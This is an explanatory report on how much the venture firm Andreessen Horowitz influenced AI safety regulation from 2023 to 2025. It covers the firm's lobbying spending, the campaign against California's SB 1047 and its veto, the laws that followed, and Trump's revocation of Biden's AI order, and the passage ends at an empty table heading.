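# How much Andreessen Horowitz influenced AI safety regulation, 2023 to 2025

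## What the firm wanted, what it spent, and the rival views of its influence

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is an American venture capital firm. It uses investors' money to buy stakes in young technology companies, hoping that a few will grow very large. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the web browser company Netscape, started it with Ben Horowitz in 2009. By January 2026 it managed about $90 billion, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq's Bloomberg article *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (2026). It held stakes in AI companies ranging from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to startups of a few people, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

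From 2023 a16z campaigned against rules on how companies develop advanced AI. By the end of 2025 California's governor had vetoed the best-known AI safety bill in the country, President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws. The firm wanted the first two outcomes, but it had also wanted Congress to override the state laws. It is harder to establish whether the firm caused any of these outcomes.

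### What the firm asked for

In June 2023, Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", a nearly 7,000-word essay arguing against the fear that AI might destroy humanity. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he told an interviewer he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. That October, he wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called a form of murder.

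In December 2023 Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would donate to political candidates for the first time and would judge them only on technology. AI was one of several causes, along with cryptocurrency and biotechnology. He wrote that the law should make AI behave within society's rules "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model, and some lawmakers use their number to decide which models a safety law covers. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, the manifesto that gave the campaign its name. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech", and accused large companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules so burdensome that only an established company can meet them.

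By 2025 the firm's lobbyists had turned this into four demands, the central one being to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares AI to computers, arguing that no single law governs how companies build them, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. In September 2025 Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said in the a16z podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that lawmakers should act when someone uses AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. He complained that listeners kept hearing "do not regulate" and missing the rest. His complaint is partly fair, but most of the laws he named already exist, and they apply once someone has broken them. Safety bills for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, aim to make developers test for dangers and guard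 against them beforehand. The two sides disagree largely about whether the law should apply before or after harm occurs.

The firm also wanted to protect open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Rules that hold developers responsible for what others later do with their models place a heavy burden on those who release them openly. Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, dismissed the idea that America could keep the technology from China.

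The third demand was to spare startups. McCune argued that five people in a garage cannot comply with rules written for companies with a thousand compliance staff. Critics find this hard to reconcile with the firm's investments in OpenAI and xAI, and one episode supports them. Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that when the New York legislator Alex Bores asked how his AI safety bill should define a small developer, a16z proposed a ceiling of $50 billion in yearly revenue from AI products. Bores observed that this would exempt practically every company in the world.

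Last, the firm wanted one national rule for AI development. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. In December 2025 the firm set out nine points for Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, including a national standard for model transparency. That standard would place a light duty on developers, so the firm's position had moved a little since Horowitz's 2023 post.

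### What it spent, and on what

The firm reported spending $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in the first part of 2025, according to TechCrunch figures reprinted by The American Bazaar. In that part of 2025, Sequoia Capital, a rival of similar standing, spent $120,000 and General Catalyst spent $500,000. a16z also slightly outspent the industry's trade group, the National Venture Capital Association, which spent $1.40 million. Birnbaum and Seddiq put the firm's spending for all of 2025 at $3.53 million, nearly double the 2024 figure. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, puts the three-year total at $6.24 million. It also lists about $1.8 million in payments to outside lobbying firms, which may already be included in that total.

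a16z spent far more on lobbying than any other venture firm. Its spending was middling compared with that of technology companies, according to figures from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and the DeepLearning.AI article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Issue One |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
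| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Issue One |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Issue One |
| a16z | $3.53 million | Birnbaum and Seddiq |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Issue One |

The DeepLearning.AI article has lower numbers for Alphabet ($13.10 million) and Microsoft ($9.36 million), which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Election spending was far larger. The Revolving Door Project found that a16z gave $47 million to Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency super PAC, and its affiliates in the 2024 elections. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates. Andreessen personally gave $4.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. Leading the Future, a super PAC for AI, launched in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had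 each given it $12.5 million as of the January 2026 filings.

Much of this spending had little to do with AI. The firm's *Lobbying Report* to the U.S. Senate for early 2025 lists eight areas of work. Three concerned digital assets, one concerned AI, including open-source AI, and one concerned health, with AI among its topics. The others were tax and the annual defense bill, which was entered twice. The report does not break down spending by area, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to AI alone. The firm listed the White House as a contact under only one area, which concerned crypto. McCune first joined to run government affairs for the crypto arm, according to The Block's *Andreesen Horowitz hires McHenry staffer as new head of government affairs*. Crypto still took a large share of the firm's later political giving. Of the $115.5 million it gave for the 2026 elections, $47.5 million went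 to Fairshake, according to a New York Times count cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*.

Political spending on crypto could still have helped the firm influence AI policy. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman, in her 2024 Senate primary, as Karpf (2024) noted in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and brought in its spokesman, Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. Politicians who had seen Fairshake's spending could have feared the same from Leading the Future before it spent anything. But Leading the Future came too late to explain the California veto, the end of Biden's order or the Senate vote of July 2025.

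### Four views of its influence

The case that a16z was a decisive force is strongest for 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the firm was "regularly the first outside call" that top White House officials and senior Republican aides made about AI. The article cites a former White House official who said the firm had a veto over nearly every AI proposal, and a person close to the White House who said it helped draft Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. It also reports that Microsoft and Amazon had told lawmakers they could compromise on federal standards, while a16z rejected any proposal with significant new duties for developers. This may be the most telling detail, because it suggests that a16z held out on its own when richer allies were ready to compromise. The White House replied that only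 Trump has a veto, and McCune agreed. Much of the testimony comes from unnamed aides, or from opponents with reason to portray the firm as powerful.

Another view is that the firm was one of many lobbying on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025. Meta and OpenAI opposed state rules on the same grounds as a16z, that a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, and Meta set up its own super PAC. Without a16z's lobbying, officials would have heard much the same request from companies with bigger budgets. AI policy also came largely "from the White House down", as Axios put it in *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). This view fits 2025 better than 2023. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington supporting broad regulation, and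 a16z was arguing against a leading developer in which it held a stake.

Other observers accept that the firm had access but doubt that it achieved much. Efforts to override state laws "have repeatedly failed", Axios wrote in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), and Perault conceded on the firm's own podcast, *Catching Up on the Current Moment*, that the summer 2025 effort had failed. Republican governors, pro-Trump influencers and child safety groups had joined to stop that first federal attempt. California and New York both enacted safety laws in 2025. By June 2026 an opinion piece, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), held that the founders' support for Trump had not protected AI. On this view, the firm won delays and provoked a backlash. But delay matters a good deal when a technology changes within months, and New York's law was much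 weaker than the bill its legislature had passed. Calling the opposition a backlash would also require evidence that the campaign provoked it, since many people were already worried about AI.

The firm's defenders say that officials simply accepted good arguments. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, called a ban on state AI laws the "correct small government position" and said a moderate federal regime would help the country win the AI race, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq's earlier article, *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Someone with those convictions would oppose regulation without being lobbied. McCune also says that a16z is catching up with groups close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, and that those groups have spent far more over ten years than the industry has, though he gave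 no figure. Perault adds that few people still want the government to license AI models, an idea that both companies and officials had suggested in 2023.

This view can be true even if the firm had a large influence. If a16z supplied the argument that changed an official's mind, it changed the outcome by means that most people think legitimate. Evidence that officials heard far more from one side than the other would count against this view. Sacks met often with the firm's lobbying team, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq.

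### Why a win does not prove influence

Political scientists who study lobbying often measure preference attainment, which is how closely an outcome matches what a group asked for. This is fairly easy to measure because both the request and the outcome are usually on record. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to infer it from timing, from what officials said and did before the lobbying started, and from cases where allies wanted different things.

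An invented example shows how much preference attainment can differ from influence. Suppose a governor had a 50% chance of vetoing a bill with no campaign against it, and a 65% chance with one. If the governor vetoes the bill, the campaigners have won completely by preference attainment, but their campaign raised the chance of a veto by only 15 percentage points. If the campaign could only have helped, there is a 50 in 65 chance, or about 77%, that the veto would have happened anyway. Preference attainment can also understate influence. A group that cuts a bill's chance of passing from 90% to 60% has had twice the effect, 30 points, but the bill will still probably pass.

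A single firm's influence is harder to judge when several lobbies push the same way. Removing any one of them might change nothing, so each would have almost no counterfactual influence alone, even though removing all of them would change the result. The second view could therefore be right about a16z without easing concerns about the industry's power.

The best-known evidence on what lobbying money buys comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009). They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on and followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, with more than 300 interviews. The side with more resources won hardly more often than the other. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, and on about six issues in ten, nothing had changed after four years. Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless,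 because existing policy already reflects the past victories of the wealthy. Their study also predates super PACs and covers Washington, not state capitals.

Even so, the finding gives a useful baseline. In California, a16z was defending existing policy, because the state had no law on frontier model safety. In Congress, it wanted a new federal law to override the states. A lobby with no special power would tend to succeed in defending existing policy and fail to change it, which is roughly what happened. Biden's order doesn't fit this pattern, because the firm wanted a change and got it, though a president can revoke an order with a signature.

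The four views disagree on three questions. The first is whether Governor Newsom would have vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, without the campaign, and how much the veto mattered once he had signed a milder safety law a year later. The second is whether the founders influenced Washington's turn from safety to acceleration under Trump or joined a candidate who already favored it. The third is how much influence the firm had over the attempt to block state AI laws nationally, since it had extraordinary access to the White House but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against what it wanted.

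## Whether the firm defeated California's safety bill, and what the veto achieved

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Fortune (2024) later credited Martin Casado, an a16z partner, with a "winning crusade" against the bill. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, and Newsom had his own reasons for vetoing it.

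### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

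The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against unauthorized access, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

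Reasonable care is the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. It depends on what a sensible developer would have done, so a developer's model could cause harm even if the developer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could sue developers who broke the law, and could seek a penalty if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million.

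The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. After amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the copy of the legislature's log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Some accounts give 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, figures that come from two press releases by Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Both Assembly counts are below the 54 votes needed to override a veto.

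### How the firm fought it

Groups representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February. Partners at a16z and some startup founders began speaking out against it only in late spring, and drew new attention to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. On June 19 the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview in which one of its partners, Midha (2024), urged people to call their Assembly members and post on Twitter. The firm also released an open letter and set up a website against the bill. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, led another letter, which more than 140 startups signed, according to From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill.

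Wiener (2024) wrote to both organizations on July 1, objecting to their "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on August 2 with a 14-page letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce and applied to developers with no connection to California. He also called it unnecessary, because building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks are already federal crimes.

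The firm also hired Jason Kinney, whom Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* describes as a "Newsom confidant". Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner in 2020, during COVID restrictions. What Kinney told Newsom about SB 1047 is not public. It is also unclear how closely the firm worked with the eight California Democrats in Congress who asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill. An a16z partner was the first to publish their letter, which suggests contact but does not show that the firm prompted the letter.

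State lobbying filings don't show how much anyone spent on SB 1047. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that total also covered dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Google's filing for the following quarter listed more than 30 bills with no breakdown of spending, LAist reported.

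### Whether its claims were true

Critics accused the firm of lying. *Lies and deception*, an article by Lovely, makes the charge most fully, listing false statements by a16z and others. The firm did not respond to a request for comment on the article, so the closest thing to a defense is Ramaswamy's earlier letter to Wiener. Wiener amended the bill ten times, so some of the firm's claims were true when it made them but false a few weeks later.

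Midha's claim that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes was false from the start. The test in early drafts was whether a developer could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities, which was demanding but not impossible. By June the standard was "reasonable assurance", and the bill stated that this did not mean certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that definition in August while complaining that it was vague, which is a fair complaint but a different one from Midha's. Later that month the legislature lowered the standard again, to reasonable care.

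The firm's objection about criminal liability had some merit until mid-August, because the bill required developers to certify their assessment of a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Ramaswamy argued that company officers would have to make uncertain judgments and could face prosecution for leaving out a remote danger. This overstated the threat, since perjury requires a person to state something they know is false. Midha went much further, telling founders and academics that they would risk jail for what other people did with their models. The perjury clause could not have created that risk. The August 15 amendments removed the clause, along with a proposed state agency for frontier models, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

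Whether the bill would have burdened startups depends on what counts as a startup. Several companies a16z had funded had raised well over $100 million, and a few might have trained a covered model, but a five-person startup would not have. Ramaswamy correctly noted that the draft at the time set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the final version added a $10 million minimum. Even without it, the rule would have reached very few companies, because by his count only about three existing models had taken as much computing to train as the bill's threshold for fine-tuning. Midha also warned that cheaper computing would soon bring small developers under the law. The $100 million minimum for training made this unlikely, because a model that cost less than that to train would not be covered.

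The dispute over open source was about the shutdown rule. Opponents argued that if developers had to be able to switch off every copy of a model, nobody could safely release one for download. Wiener replied that the bill had never required shutdown for altered copies outside the developer's control. Ramaswamy read the July draft as exempting altered copies but not original models. The final text settled this by limiting the requirement to models "controlled by a developer". But developers still had to take reasonable care that altered versions would not cause critical harm, which is harder with open-source models.

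Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, made that objection without a16z's exaggerations. Its president, Mark Surman, feared that the bill would make developers responsible for a whole chain of later changes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. He also said Mozilla favored AI regulation. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, wanted lawmakers to target specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Even Lovely's article credits Dean Ball, a policy writer, with good-faith criticism. After the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill so that audits, whistleblower protections and transparency could be considered separately.

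The charge of dishonesty is therefore justified for Midha's claims about proof and jail. It is weaker for Ramaswamy's letter, which was one-sided but cited the bill's text. False claims can still influence politics, and a correction six weeks later may not reach the people who heard them. The legislature nevertheless passed the bill by wide margins, but Senate votes against it rose from one to nine between May and August, even though the amendments had weakened it. The firm's campaign may have contributed to that shift, as may opposition from Google, OpenAI and the members of Congress.

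### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. This objection resembles a16z's demand to regulate use instead of development, but Newsom rejected much of the rest of the firm's case. Ramaswamy had called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", while Newsom wrote that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He also thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

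Newsom's stated reasons probably don't fully explain the veto. He warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law, while a16z had spent months warning that the bill was too broad. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power, so some other difference between the bills must have mattered. The most obvious one is that SB 53 requires far less of companies.

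Newsom was also unlikely to sign any such bill. He had vetoed limits on driverless trucks in 2023 and did so again in 2024, and he talked often about keeping California's lead in AI. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Politico, 2024) called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year". It also quoted Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, who doubted he would sign a bill that faced so much organized opposition from an industry the state relies on for tax revenue. Days before deciding, however, Newsom said that his decision on bills like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times. If he meant it, lobbying could have mattered a great deal, though he may have just wanted to sound open-minded.

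Several people were more likely than a16z to have been that last caller. Ron Conway, an investor and longtime supporter of Newsom, had given more than $100,000 to help him defeat the 2021 recall. According to Transformer, Conway also held stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and lobbied hard against the bill. Pelosi was close to Newsom and opposed the bill publicly. Observers told Politico that she also wanted to weaken Wiener, who was likely to run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely contacted the state legislature but had not expected the bill to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta also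 weakened a16z's argument that the bill favored large companies over small ones.

The bill also had strong support, which would have given Newsom plenty of political cover to sign it. Elon Musk endorsed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic wrote that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had helped to write.

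The writer Scott Alexander gave the losing side's account on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. He called a16z's campaign "especially public-facing, confrontational, and dishonest", but concluded that the firm was "only one of several major players" and perhaps not the one with the most political clout. He thought Conway mattered more and that Newsom owed him favors. Alexander's judgment is somewhat credible because his sources had every reason to blame a16z, but they were outside the governor's office and could only guess at what persuaded Newsom.

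The firm may have had more influence indirectly, through Fei-Fei Li. Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. She did not disclose that a16z had invested in her startup, World Labs. According to Lovely, the House Democrats cited her article, Pelosi cited Li and the House Democrats, and OpenAI then cited the opposition of Pelosi and her colleagues in its letter. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group to draft new guardrails.

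This sequence shows how one argument can look like the independent opinion of several important people, but it does not show that a16z started the argument. Li had her own academic reasons to defend open models, and she already knew Newsom, having interviewed him on stage earlier that year. Lofgren's committee had its own staff and expertise. It is fair to criticize Li and Fortune for not disclosing a16z's investment, but the investment is not evidence that a16z chose her words.

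Newsom would more likely than not have vetoed SB 1047 even without a16z. He would still have faced opposition from Conway, Pelosi and three of the largest AI developers, and he was himself reluctant to regulate the industry. The firm probably raised the chance of a veto. It helped turn a state bill that had passed its first Senate vote almost unopposed into a national controversy, which made signing it politically harder.

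### What the veto bought

Newsom's working group was the starting point for SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office said it turned companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amend it.

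| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (signed, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, testing, reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models | Publish a safety framework |
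| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over failure to take reasonable care | No new duty of care | No new duty of care |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

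The veto delayed regulation less than the year between the two California bills suggests. SB 1047's basic duties would have begun in 2025, but its audits and its penalties for harmful violations would have started only on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. The veto did more to weaken the requirements. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish a safety plan and follow it. SB 53's $1 million fine is also trivial for a company spending billions on computing.

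Amendments in August weakened SB 1047 before it reached the governor, but the bill kept a duty of care and an audit requirement. The AI researcher Gary Marcus went too far when he told KQED that the amendments had left it "watered down" and largely symbolic.

SB 53 came close to what Ball had proposed, with transparency rules and whistleblower protections but no audits. a16z still disliked it, though its complaint was milder than the one it had made about SB 1047. When Newsom signed the bill, McCune wrote on X that it made some allowance for startups but was wrong to regulate how companies develop AI.

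In New York, a16z again sought a veto. By August 2025 the firm and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" to persuade Governor Hochul to block the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). She signed a much weaker law instead. Her amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and made the law apply to companies based on their revenue rather than their spending on computing. Much of the new text followed SB 53, so California's retreat from SB 1047 also gave New York a weaker model to copy. Although a16z did not get its veto, the amendments gave it most of what it would have gained from one. Other technology companies wanted the same changes, so the firm's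 share of the credit is as uncertain as it is in California.

The campaign did little to stop states from regulating AI in general. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most dealt with narrower issues such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act imposed general safety duties on frontier developers. Some of the other laws fit a16z's preference for regulating how AI is used, though a company operating nationwide still has to follow all of them.

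SB 1047 was a clear defeat for its supporters, but the lasting result in both states was weaker regulation. Legislators established that a state may regulate frontier developers, which a16z had argued against, but dropped most of the duties that would have forced those companies to change what they do. California revisited one of the dropped duties in September 2026, when it enacted new laws on AI auditing.

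## Whether the firm caused Washington's turn from safety to acceleration

In late 2023 the Biden administration treated advanced AI as a technology whose dangers the government should track. By July 2025 the Trump administration's stated aim was to win a race against China. a16z had pressed for this change throughout, and by then several of its former staff worked in the government. But Trump promised to cancel Biden's order on AI seven months before he discussed it over dinner with the firm's founders.

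### Biden's order and the firm's objections

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main requirement for frontier developers was to report information. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 1047, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies did not need permission to train or release models. Biden also asked the department to study the risks of open-source models.

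On November 3 Andreessen, Horowitz and Martin Casado joined other technologists in a letter warning Biden against restricting open-source AI, according to McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*. A month later, for a Senate forum on AI risk, Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, made the regulatory capture argument against licensing. He added that limits on open models would hurt academics who cannot afford to build their own, and that slowing American AI would help China. Biden's order contained no licensing scheme, so the argument about licensing was aimed at Congress, where Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed one.

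Both documents falsely claimed that AI's "black box" problem had been solved. Critics call AI models black boxes because even their developers cannot fully explain how the models reach an answer. The letter to Biden said recent advances had resolved this, and the firm told the UK Parliament the same. Casado's Senate statement said the industry had "now solved" it. In June 2024 Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, conceded on X that the claim was wrong. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

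The mistake mattered to the firm's case for open-source AI, which Casado claimed is safer because thousands of people can inspect it for flaws. Inspection works for ordinary software, which people can read line by line. But a model consists largely of billions of numbers, and if nobody can interpret them, publishing them reveals much less about what the model might do. Still, there is little sign that the claim changed policy, since Biden had already signed his executive order on AI and did not withdraw it.

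The firm may have had more success on open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department finished the study Biden had asked for and advised against restricting open models for now. The firm wanted that result, but so did Meta, Mozilla and many academics.

### Trump's pledge came first

Trump made the earliest reported promise to cancel the order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he said he would do it on his first day and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans. His argument was about free speech, not startups, open-source models or China. He accused Biden's homeland security secretary of using AI to censor political speech.

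The Republican platform committee adopted the pledge on July 8, 2024, promising to repeal the "dangerous" order and support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". On July 16, Andreessen and Horowitz explained on their podcast why they were backing Trump. Andreessen said they had dined with Trump for three hours ten days earlier at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. The dinner was therefore within days of the platform vote, and perhaps just before it. Andreessen read the AI pledge aloud and said they had "discussed all these topics and confirmed all this".

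In the Techdirt article on the founders' support for Trump, Mike Masnick reads the podcast as proof that they wanted access above all. He also says they were delighted that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. The passages he quotes don't show Trump rewriting anything about AI. The word "confirmed" suggests that the founders asked about a position Trump already held, and the platform repeated the free speech theme of the December rally.

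Masnick's argument about access is stronger. The founders complained at length that Biden would not meet them, though they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. Andreessen later gave a policy reason for their anger. He recalled Biden officials saying that two or three big companies would dominate AI under close government control, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog. If his recollection of these private meetings is accurate, the officials described something far more drastic than the order Biden signed.

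It is very unlikely that a16z caused Trump to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had already attacked the order by name, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025 in a single document that rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. He would probably have included it without the firm's influence.

The firm could still have made Trump more likely to act on the pledge. He "hadn't campaigned on AI", according to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI*, and a rally promise can easily come to nothing unless donors keep asking about it. The firm could also help decide what replaced the order, which the pledge left almost entirely open. Trump's own views at the dinner were mixed. Horowitz recalled him saying AI was "very scary" but America had to beat China to it.

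### What the revocation ended

Developers no longer had to report to the Commerce Department, which had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but never finished it. Fortune (2025) reported that on January 23 Trump signed a second order, which required officials to review everything done under Biden's order but did not name the policies to be removed.

Much of Biden's policy survived this review for a while. The US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that tested models, kept operating. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give it early access to their models, so ending mandatory reporting did not cancel those agreements. Biden's separate order on building data centers on federal land lasted until the summer. His national security memorandum on AI may have lasted until June 2026. Leodex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in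 military and intelligence* is the source for that date, but it wrongly describes another order from the same month as mandatory.

The immediate effect on companies was therefore small. The greater loss was the legal duty in Biden's order, the only general federal requirement that frontier developers report their safety test results to the government. After January 2025, the government depended on developers to share those results voluntarily.

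### How the language changed

Opinion in Washington began to shift well before the 2024 election. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and wanted regulation. In May 2024, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before legislating. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced AI was so dangerous.

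Politico attributed much of this to a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by a16z, Nvidia, smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Obernolte had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. This is some of the best evidence that lobbying changed minds in Washington, but it supports giving a16z only part of the credit. Lieu also objected, reasonably and independently of any lobbyist, that nobody had yet shown him a specific harm that a new law would prevent.

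The other side was lobbying too. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a network funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, technology advisers who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given the think tank RAND more than $15 million for research on AI and biosecurity. A RAND researcher privately sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies, and RAND said funders did not influence its findings.

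The article also shows that others besides a16z feared regulatory capture. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who wanted more attention to present harms such as bias, warned that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Lawmakers could hear that argument from people who had no stake in startups and did not like the firm's politics.

The Trump administration made the change official. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be protecting themselves from competitors. His argument closely resembled a16z's, but Vance, a former venture capitalist, had already made it as a senator in July 2024. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick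 complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security. But the center continued to test models for security risks.

### Whether the AI Action Plan was the firm's plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan, which had more than 90 recommendations, on July 23, 2025. The plan matched most of what a16z had publicly requested.

| What a16z wanted | What the plan recommended |
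|---|---|
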